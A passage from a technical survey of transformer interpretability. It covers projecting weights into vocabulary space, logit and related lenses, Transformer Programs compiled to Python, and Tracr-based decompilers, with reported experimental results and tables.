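where A is the source model, B is the receiving one and E_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B's embedding matrix. Here they needed an accurate conversion and no one had to read the result, so they did not use the transpose.

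Three of 11 runs reached about 70% accuracy on IMDB, where guessing gives 50%, but only when the hidden states came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. The other eight did not clearly beat chance. Some sentiment information can evidently pass through the vocabulary, but not reliably. A trained linear map does much better. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that used such a map to join independently trained models with minimal loss of performance.

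### MAPS: scoring heads against known relations

Hand-picked lists can't show how many heads do something recognisable. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that scores each head's value-output table, M = W_E W_VO W_U, against lists of word pairs that express a relation, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k highest entries in row s of M. For most relations k is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies.

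A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. In Pythia, an openly released family of models, the country-capital list has 32 pairs, so five successes are enough. To check that this threshold is not too low, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads.

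They tested 20 relations, including translation, verb tenses and copying. For prompts such as "This is a document about England", the first test checked whether "London" was among the top tokens in each head's projected output, then compared the results with the head's score. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. It was only 0.49 for product to company and 0.36 for a word's last letter, so for some relations the table poorly predicts what heads do in context. The score and the output check both use the vocabulary projection, so high correlations do not prove that the rest of the model uses the output in the same way.

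Elhelo and Geva tested that more directly by removing the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and measuring accuracy on questions that need that relation. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of random heads, and with accuracy on control tasks that need other relations.

| Relation (Pythia 12B) | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
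|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The country-capital result is strong because removing the heads for that relation eliminates one ability and leaves performance on the control tasks intact, even though the heads were found without running the model. The comparative heads are less specific, since removing them also hurt performance on the control tasks. The control tasks are a better comparison than the random heads, which came from all layers, whereas relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. In the Llama models, the drops in performance were often smaller.

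MAPS also found the name-copying and capital-city heads that earlier studies had identified in GPT-2 small and medium, plus 25 and 46 others that do similar things. Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads lower the score of the related word for at least one relation, instead of raising it.

A list of relations decided in advance misses any relation not on it. Dar and colleagues looked for the largest entries in the whole table, but Elhelo and Geva point out that these tend to involve tokens with long embedding vectors and may all come from a few rows. They instead chose the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_VO lengthens most, listed the top five entries in each row and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the two selections shared almost no pairs. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, maps periods of time to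 longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

The shares were 60% to 96% in middle and upper layers but only 20% to 60% in early and final layers. MAPS covers only the value-output matrix, so it can't explain when a head attends to a country. It also misses positional behaviour and anything else that can't be expressed as pairs of single tokens.

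### Whether the middle layers use the output vocabulary

The low figures for early layers point to the main objection, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, that projecting a middle layer assumes a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Residual connections make this plausible, because a vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. But a layer can read a concept from one direction and write it to another, and nothing in training prevents that. The input side has a similar problem, because later heads never read a raw embedding. For every model except Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva therefore first pass the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward layer.

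Researchers have examined the assumption mainly through the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the final normalisation and W_U to a hidden state from any layer, which amounts to deleting all the later layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one with depth. Belrose and colleagues found that the method works much less well in several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average predictions at most layers differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

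GPT-2, the model on which Dar and colleagues mainly tested their method, is thus an unusually favourable case.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects the drift with a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(x) = logit lens(xA + b)

Training minimizes the KL divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model compared. However, it can predict the output well without accurately describing the layer, because its parameters A and b can learn to guess the answer from early clues.

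Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens multiplies a hidden state by a matrix J before applying the unembedding matrix W_U. J is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change at that layer on the final layer at the same and later positions. Setting J to the identity gives the logit lens.

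On one multi-step prompt, the Jacobian lens ranked "color" first in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then the answer "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most often and the tuned lens least often. On the multi-step prompts, deleting the Jacobian lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either other lens.

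In the first third of the layers, the three lenses rarely agreed on the top token, and none gave meaningful words. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in these layers, and its advantage came from b, which is the same for every input. The corrections therefore improve readings of the middle layers, where the logit lens was already partly usable, but don't make the early layers readable. *U-Space* (2026) describes a later variant, the R-Lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly by limiting the errors that build up in computing J.

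Even where the lenses work, most of a hidden state lies outside the vocabulary directions. Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states as combinations of a few Jacobian directions, usually no more than 25, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. That small part has a large influence on what the model can put into words. When they swapped one concept for another by changing only this part of the representation, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed only the rest. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, predicts that the lens will be useful in practice but only in limited ways, such as generating hypotheses during audits.

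*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its residual stream. These vectors can steer the model even when the logit lens doesn't reveal what they do. If the logit lens maps a vector to a list of unrelated words, that is therefore not evidence that the vector does nothing.

These experiments project activations, whereas Dar and colleagues project weights, but the results still bear on the weight tables because a head reads from and writes to the same stream. If the vocabulary scores in the first third of a model mean little, a table whose inputs and outputs are those scores can't mean much either. The lenses and the removal tests in MAPS give the tables better support in the upper half.

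### Neurons that mix several concepts

A vector can be in the right basis and still give an unreadable list of tokens because it combines several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) addresses this with a method called ROTATE, which searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions whose vocabulary scores are concentrated on few tokens. It measures this concentration by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. After finding one such direction, called a channel, ROTATE masks the channel's main tokens and searches again, 50 times in all.

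The researchers tested neurons in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that activated it, then wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons and 17% to 25% for random ones. On Gemma only, the researchers also tried splitting the plain projection by repeatedly taking and masking its top tokens, which did no better than chance.

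That last result is evidence against reading a neuron's plain list of top tokens as an inventory of its functions. It is compatible with the readable neurons that Dar and colleagues displayed, which were a selected minority. ROTATE's scores don't test the weights alone, because the descriptions also drew on activating texts. Avrahamy and colleagues also chose layers where they expected a good match with the vocabulary.

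### What the projection preserves

With a true right inverse, and normalisation handled separately, the projected weights preserve every product in the model, but they are too large to read or to run practically. The tables for GPT-2 medium's attention heads alone would have almost 2 trillion entries. The readable version uses the transpose and keeps perhaps 50 entries per table. It no longer determines the model's output, so there are no answers to compare and no match accuracy to report. Neither Dar and colleagues nor Elhelo and Geva ran a replacement test with a shortened table.

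Projecting the weights into embedding space annotates them, but the model is still needed. The projection is useful for finding parts worth testing, and Zhang and colleagues list it among six standard methods for locating the components behind a behaviour. This can work well, as in MAPS, where the tables identify candidate heads without running the model, and removing those heads shows whether the model relies on them. To replace the model, a translation must also specify how the parts run together. The RASP dialect of Huang and colleagues does this by combining tables over tokens and positions into an executable program.

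## Transformers trained so that they convert to Python

Friedman and colleagues restricted the transformer before training it so that the trained model could be converted to a Python program. They call these models Transformer Programs. Unlike a projected word table, which can show what a head responds to, the converted program can be run.

The method cannot translate an existing model such as GPT-2, so a researcher who wants a program has to train a new model of the restricted kind. The Python code computes the same function as the finished model by construction, but only experiments can show whether a restricted model learns a task as well as an ordinary transformer does.

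### Named variables and matching rules

Each block in a Transformer Program appends its output to the residual stream as a new named variable with its own coordinates, whereas the blocks in an ordinary transformer all add their outputs to the same coordinates. A categorical variable with k possible values takes up k coordinates, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. If the model has L layers of H heads that each add one categorical variable, and no other blocks, the stream's final width is (2 + L × H) × k.

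Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A k × k table of zeros and ones replaces the query-key matrix of decimals. Each row has a single 1, so every query value is paired with exactly one key value. Attention is hard, meaning that the head attends only to the nearest position with a matching key and copies the value there. If no position matches, it attends to a special token at the start of the sequence. An average over several positions would not generally be one of the k permitted values, so the next layer could not treat it as a category.

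The model has a second type of head because copying from one position doesn't help with counting. This head applies the same kind of rule but adds up a number from every matching position, which gives a count if that number is always 1.

Each feed-forward layer reads only two categorical variables and outputs one new category. When each variable can take k = 8 values, there are 64 possible inputs, so running the layer on all of them gives a complete lookup table, whatever its weights are.

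Only the last step, a linear classifier, remains continuous. It has a decimal weight for each combination of a variable's value and a possible answer. For each answer, it adds up the weights that apply, multiplying by the count where the variable is a count, and it picks the answer with the highest total. Friedman and colleagues describe the model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier, and the readable code covers only the feature extractor.

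### Training with a falling temperature

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and there is no small adjustment between reading the token and reading the position. During training, the model therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options. If option i has the learned score z_i, its weight is

y_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)

where g_i is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is the temperature. This is the Gumbel-Softmax. The noise makes the model try out different options, and the temperature determines how evenly it mixes them. Without noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3. At 0.1 the first option gets 0.99995. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, then kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

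After that, the conversion to code is mechanical, and the resulting program computes the same function as the discrete network. Each head becomes a function that gives the matching key value for every query value, and each feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table. The converter merges branches with the same result, removes those that can never run and replaces index numbers with readable values such as letters. For one of the bracket tasks, this clean-up reduced the program from 9,975 lines to 892.

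### A two-head program, line by line

The smallest example in the paper learns to complete a pattern. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the correct output is the number that followed that letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. If the letter is new, the answer is "unknown". The model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Friedman and colleagues trained it five times and kept the best run, which made no errors on held-out sequences. In condensed form, its program is:

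```
match_1 = {0:7, 1:0, 2:1, 3:2, 4:3, 5:4, 6:5, 7:6, 8:7, 9:0}
head_1  = token at the nearest earlier p with p == match_1[my position]

match_2 = {a:a, b:b, c:c, d:d, anything else: padding}
head_2  = token at the nearest earlier p with head_1[p] == match_2[my token]
```

The first line is the first head's matching rule, which uses positions as both query and key. Position 2 matches position 1, position 3 matches position 2, and so on. The second line copies the token at the matched position, so head_1 holds the previous token at almost every position.

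The third line pairs each letter with itself. The fourth uses the current token as the query and head_1 as the key, so a letter matches any earlier position just after the same letter. The head copies the number at that position. If the current token is a number, it matches only padding, which never occurs in these inputs, so the head defaults to the start token.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
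|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| head_1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| head_2 | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

At position 7, the letter "a" matches position 2, where head_1 is "a", and the head copies the 1. The first "b", at position 3, has no match and gets the start token, which the classifier maps to "unknown". Together the two heads form an induction head.

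The network learned a rule for position 9 that a programmer would be unlikely to write, since it points to position 0 instead of position 8. The rule is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter, and head_2 finds matches only at positions that hold numbers.

### How well the restricted models learn

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five tasks. They got 98.4% right on the double histogram task, which involves counting how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current token, and 75.7% on listing the distinct tokens in order of frequency.

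Standard transformers did better than the restricted model on most of the tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, possibly because the restricted model has counting built in. Without the counting heads and the feed-forward layers that read counts, its accuracy fell from 100% to 83.2% on the histogram and from 98.4% to 55.9% on the double histogram. Longer inputs and larger vocabularies hurt both kinds of model, but hurt the restricted one far more. With 16 symbols and inputs of up to 16 tokens, the gap on the hardest task was over 50 percentage points.

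The results on language tasks were closer. The baselines in this table ignore context. For named entities, the baseline gives each word its most common label, and for the other tasks it classifies a text by the words it contains, regardless of order.

| Task | Baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Question type | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
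| Film review sentiment | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The standard transformers in the table were small models trained on each dataset, starting from ready-made word vectors, so the table doesn't compare Transformer Programs with pretrained language models. On sentiment and subjectivity, the baseline does about as well as either transformer, so those results are weak evidence about whether the restricted attention is good enough. The named-entity and question results are better evidence because both transformers clearly beat the baseline there.

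Readers can understand some of these decisions from the code. To tell places from organisations, the named-entity program copies a variable from the previous word and raises the score for a place if that word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In". The groups are also learned, and readers have to guess what each one represents from its list of words.

A program can also be accurate without containing the expected algorithm. One sorting program with more than 99% accuracy is about 300 lines long, not counting the classifier weights. One of its heads checks whether the input contains a 4, and if it does, the classifier makes 4 a more likely output at positions three to six. Friedman and colleagues found many such rules of thumb, along with some more sensible strategies. They suggest reading the larger programs as collections of features that can be understood separately, instead of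 as single algorithms.

To find out why training fails on longer inputs, the researchers studied string reversal, which a short program solves at any length. The first attention head finds the end of the string, the feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. For strings of up to 16 tokens, three networks trained from random starting values reached only about 24% accuracy. When the researchers set both heads' variables and matching rules by hand, along with the variables that the feed-forward layer reads, two runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. Leaving only the second head's matching rule to training gave between 18% and 40%, while leaving only the feed-forward layer's choice of variables to training still gave about 95%. The format can therefore express the solution, and training fails mostly because it doesn't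 find the right attention choices.

The format also expresses some operations badly. The usual RASP sorting program selects all smaller numbers, but a single head can't do this because each query value matches only one key value. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches per query value, accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand.

### Whole answers and a missing label

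All these scores on the algorithmic tasks count output tokens separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, also counted how often the whole answer was right. They trained 2,160 models on the same seven tasks and two versions of addition, one of which has letters as hints to mark the place of each digit. These are the scores of the best model for each task:

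| Task | Whole answers correct | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.73% | 75.12% |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45% | 82.89% |
| Addition with hints | 39.66% | 91.52% |
| Brackets, two types | 95.75% | 99.35% |
| Double histogram | 97.45% | 98.41% |
| Brackets, one type | 98.60% | 99.89% |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |

A program that always gets exactly one of five output tokens wrong scores 80% on tokens and 0% on whole answers. In frequency ranking and addition, the scored tokens also include the filler after a short answer, so a program can earn credit for filler. An addition program can therefore get three quarters of the tokens right but almost no whole answers.

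The histogram program had a perfect score but still makes an error. Given seven copies of the number 4, it should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6. The input's length and symbols are within the range used in training. Lee and colleagues found the error with an existing verifier for Transformer Programs, which encodes the discrete model and the task's definition as logical constraints. The solver Z3 then searches for an input on which the model's output violates the definition. The researchers count such an input as a counterexample only if the Python program also gets it wrong.

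Reading the code explained the failure. The rule for 4 matches every position that holds a 4, including the current one, and the head adds 1 for each match, so the program correctly counts 7. But it cannot output 7, because the classifier's table has columns only for the answers 1 to 6. Its labels come from the training data, in which no example had 7 as an answer.

Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs with one to seven values drawn from six symbols consist of seven identical values, so a random test sample can easily miss them all. Lee and colleagues ran a second histogram model, with the same architecture but a different random seed, on every input. It failed on 42: all six inputs with seven identical values, and 36 of the 216 in which some value occurs six times. The missing column can't explain those 36 failures, because 6 was already among the labels.

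The researchers then added many examples with large counts and retrained the whole model from five seeds. All five networks got all 335,922 inputs right. This amounts to a proof that the networks are correct for inputs of this size, though it doesn't cover longer ones.

The repaired program still does more than output the count. On seven 4s, it computes the count, 7, and also adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49. In the classifier, the count of 7 favours the answer 6 over 7 by about 16 points, while the sum of 49 favours 7 by about 90. The other contributions together favour 6 by about 61, which leaves 7 ahead by 13. The correct answer depends on a balance of decimal weights that the readable part of the code doesn't show.

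A failing program for frequency ranking shows the same difficulty. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the best program from the first round gives 4, 4, 1. At the second position, one head correctly counts four 4s. Without this count, the classifier scores the right answer, 3, slightly above 4, at 15.89 to 15.80. The count lowers the score of 3 by 8.58 but that of 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4. After retraining on more examples with ties, the new program gives 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count has the wrong effect on the scores. Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors this way, but each program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and they did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either.

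Adding training examples didn't always work. On the sorting task, after about 30 exploratory retraining runs, only one of five seeds passed the exhaustive check with the chosen data mixture.

The verifier can be slow even on short sequences. For the double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors in sequences of seven tokens, including the start token. With eight tokens, it had not finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. Finding errors can be much easier than ruling them out. The reversal program, which gets 99.79% of whole answers right, turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The best addition program, after improvements to the data and settings, gets 76.3% of answers right and computes 19 + 22 as 31.

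Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, apply similar solvers to C-RASP, a simple language for describing what transformers can compute. They connect it to Lustre, a language that has efficient verification tools. They also learn C-RASP programs from examples by local search, without first training a transformer.

### Accuracy lost in making choices discrete

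The code is guaranteed to agree only with the discrete model. While the temperature is still high, researchers are training and scoring a soft network, which mixes its options. Lee and colleagues report that partway through training, at epoch 71, an addition model got 90.50% of whole answers right, while the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16%. The scoring doesn't explain the gap, because they scored the program on the answer's digits alone, which is if anything the more lenient standard.

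This probably happens because later layers adapt to the mixtures. If a head takes 60% of its input from one variable and 40% from another, the layers above it learn to use that blend. Extraction replaces the blend with the first variable alone, so the later layers receive an input they were not trained on. Lowering the temperature gradually gives them time to adjust, but often not enough. The same addition run ended at 56.12% after 500 epochs. On the double histogram, five models all exceeded 99.89% in soft form, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

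Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) had tried to fix this part of the method in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*. They gradually replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also let heads combine matching rules with graded scores and added position information to the counting heads. In their experiments, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8% on the double histogram and from 76.4% to 80.8% on frequency ranking, and the programs were shorter on every algorithmic task. The double histogram gain is less impressive because Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.4% on that task with the original method. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes for frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

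Besides being hard to train, some programs in this format need many layers or large lookup tables. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand to see what the tasks require. Their addition program needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers because carries move one digit per layer. Their frequency-ranking program has only two layers but uses a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V the number of symbols. With eight positions and six symbols, the table has about 260,000 entries. Programs with fewer layers or smaller tables may exist.

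### The Discrete Transformer and fitted formulas

Categories are a poor fit for arithmetic on real numbers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of Friedman and colleagues to create the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream holds separate numbers instead. Each head copies one number from one position. Each small feed-forward module normally reads two numbers and computes a third. The output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the stream. Training again lowers a temperature until the choices are discrete.

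Here the researchers have to infer the code, because it does not follow directly from the weights. For each head, they test on validation data whether it always looks back a fixed number of positions or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. In the cases they examined, heads that fit neither pattern had no effect on the output. For each feed-forward module, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the data. They then work backwards from the output, dropping variables with very small weights and replacing each remaining one with its inferred rule or formula.

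One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Writing x for the present bit and p for the previous one, the extracted program computes

V = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56V + 0.17x + 0.17p

This expands to about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01, which is close to the exact rule x + p − 2xp. The four possible inputs give results within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so rounding always gives the right answer. The two constants of 0.41 mean nothing by themselves, and the rule is visible only after simplification.

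The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. They also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. The worst failures were dividing a binary number by 3, with 67% accuracy, and simulating motion in a magnetic field, with 2%. The extraction did not cause these failures, because the network had learned both tasks badly.

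Zhang and colleagues report each program's root-mean-square error as a measure of how faithful the extraction is. For division by 3, the program's error is 0.469, which is the square root of the network's own training loss of 0.220. The magnetic task shows the same agreement, with an error of 10.6 and a loss of 112. This suggests that they measured the error against the correct answers and not against the network. If so, a low error shows that a program solves its task, but it doesn't separately show that the program matches the network.

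The programs can also contain constants that depend on the training format. For example, the program for running totals adds the current number to the number nine positions back. In training, each sequence had ten inputs followed by their totals, so the next input to add was always nine positions before the latest total. With twenty inputs, the same program would add the wrong numbers.

The program a network learns depends on its architecture. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally compares them in a feed-forward module. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward modules, the network learned to do the same job with a head that copies the largest value in a two-number window. A program extracted from a purpose-built network is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.

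## Networks trained to read weights and write code

Researchers had to design a separate test for each type of component to extract code from the Discrete Transformer. Another approach is to train a second network, called a decompiler, to do the whole translation from weights to source code. A decompiler is a type of meta-model, which is a network that takes another network's weights as input. Training one requires hundreds of thousands of examples of weights paired with the right code. Nobody has such examples for ordinary transformers, but a compiler can produce pairs by translating code into weights.

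### How Tracr turns a program into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner and colleagues describe a compiler for programs written in RASP. One of their example programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, selects the current position and all earlier ones, and averages their marks.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
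| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance.
3. It turns each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head and each element-wise operation into a small feed-forward block.
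4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Independent blocks can share a layer.
5. It gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, one per possible value for a category and a single one for a number.
6. It writes the result into ordinary weight matrices.

Tracr's feed-forward blocks for categories are lookup tables. For an attention head, Tracr builds a query-key matrix that gives each selected pair of positions a score of 1 and every other pair 0. It gives the start token a score of 1/2, then multiplies all the scores by 100. After the softmax, the selected positions share almost all the attention equally, because their scores are 100 and the start token's is only 50. If a position selects nothing, the head attends mostly to the start token, which then has the highest score. The value-output matrix copies the variable being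 averaged into the coordinates reserved for the result.

The compiled example's residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the tokens, positions and constants, and the other two hold the mark and the output.

The Tracr compiler is deterministic, so every program that compiles produces a network whose source code is known. An engineer could write a decompiler by hand, but Baker argues in the master's thesis *Inverse Tracr* (2023) that it would work only on Tracr's output. A learned decompiler might generalise to less regular weights.

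### A decompiler for compiled programs

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 random programs and their compiled weights. Their program generator starts with a pool of two variables, the tokens and their positions. It repeatedly picks one of five RASP functions at random, favouring those that are common in handwritten programs, fills in arguments of the right type from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. Later, it removes variables once it has used them, so the pool shrinks until only the program's output remains. The researchers discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly. The remaining programs had 5 to 12 lines.

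The decompiler writes four tokens for each line of code, one for the function and three for its inputs. The histogram program, for example, becomes:

| Line | Function | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | select | tokens | tokens | equal |
| 2 | count selected | line 1 | empty | empty |

Thurnherr and Riesen turned each weight matrix into one input token by flattening it into a list of numbers, adding a label for its type, layer and head, and padding the list to a standard length. Their decompiler is a transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Its encoder reads all the matrices, and its decoder writes the program one token at a time.

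The researchers tested it on 1,000 new programs from the same generator. When the decoder continued from its own earlier output, as it would in real use, the results were:

| Decompiler's output | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Identical to the source code | 26% |
| Different code with the same behaviour | 47% |
| Valid code with different behaviour | 18% |
| Code that does not compile | 9% |

73% of the outputs were functionally equivalent to the source. In one case, the source took the absolute value of a count, while the decompiler's version replaced negative numbers with zero. Counts are never negative, so the two functions have the same lookup table, and no decompiler could tell from that table which one the programmer wrote.

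In a second test, the decoder predicted each token from the correct preceding code instead of its own output. Exact matches rose to 30%, but only 60% of the programs compiled and 41% were functionally equivalent. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that the decoder could no longer stay consistent with its own earlier choices.

The 73% figure is hard to judge because Thurnherr and Riesen don't report how often a program chosen without looking at the weights would have matched. In a sample of 10,000 training programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had duplicate code. This makes it easier to match a program's behaviour than its code.

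### Weights that training has changed

The main objection is that a decompiler may learn the conventions of the compiler and nothing that applies to trained networks. Most compiled weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained weights are dense and variables can share dimensions. The order of the neurons also matters to a decompiler. A feed-forward layer with 16 neurons computes the same function in any of about 21 trillion orders. Training can produce any of them, but a compiler follows a fixed rule. Thurnherr and Riesen themselves list the difference between compiled and trained weights as an obstacle to practical use.

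Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by keeping their weights fixed and training one matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original stored each token's target position as a category, with one coordinate per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The source program may therefore no longer describe the network exactly after training, in which case a decompiler trained on pairs of programs and compressed models learns from partly wrong labels.

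Baker trained and tested a separate decompiler for each of three kinds of weights. The first kind came straight from Tracr. For the second, he compressed compiled models to half their original stream width. For the third, he started from random weights and trained all of them to imitate a compiled model.

| Weights | Networks in the dataset | Tokens correct | Programs over 70% correct | Programs fully correct |
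|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 900,000 | 73.04% | 58.41% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.38% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained from random weights | 71,000 | 60.18% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Scores fall as the weights become more like those of ordinary networks, as expected if the objection is right. But the datasets also shrink, and Baker used a smaller decompiler for the last two rows, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline is due to the weights. The token scores also lack a baseline. Baker's format fills unused arguments with a standard marker, so a decompiler could get some tokens right without reading the weights.

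The last row is still an easier test than an ordinary network would be, because Baker trained those networks to reproduce the output of every block in the compiled model as well as its final answers. This pushes them to follow the program step by step, whereas ordinary training rewards only the answers.

Even on compiled weights, Baker's decompiler recovered far fewer whole programs than Thurnherr and Riesen's. His programs could be longer, up to 15 lines, and his decompiler predicted all the tokens at once, so it could not adjust later lines to fit earlier ones. He also scored programs line by line in a fixed order, so one missing line could make every later line count as wrong. The most common real errors involved element-wise operations. Tracr can merge several of these into one feed-forward layer, and the decompiler often missed some of them or confused similar functions, such as "less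 than" and "less than or equal".

More realistic training data might help. *TracrBench* uses language models to write RASP programs, which could replace random ones. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to reproduce the layers of a compiled model, which puts a known algorithm inside dense weights. In training data made this way, the known code would describe only the added algorithm, not the rest of the language model.

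### Meta-models that answer questions

According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues used meta-models both to write RASP code from compiled weights and to detect trojans (also called backdoors), which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs, in image models. Detecting a trojan requires only a yes or no, not a whole program, and the training examples can be ordinary trained networks because researchers know which ones they have tampered with. *Meta-Models* (2024) later adapted the architecture to read activations instead of weights.

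In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of tiny one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent. They first asked it to predict the output of a feed-forward block for a given input, and its accuracy stopped rising at 45%. Because the block adds its result to its input, the input alone gives some information about the output. The language model had learned to use this shortcut instead of reading the weights, and a classifier given only the input scored about the same, 45.1%.

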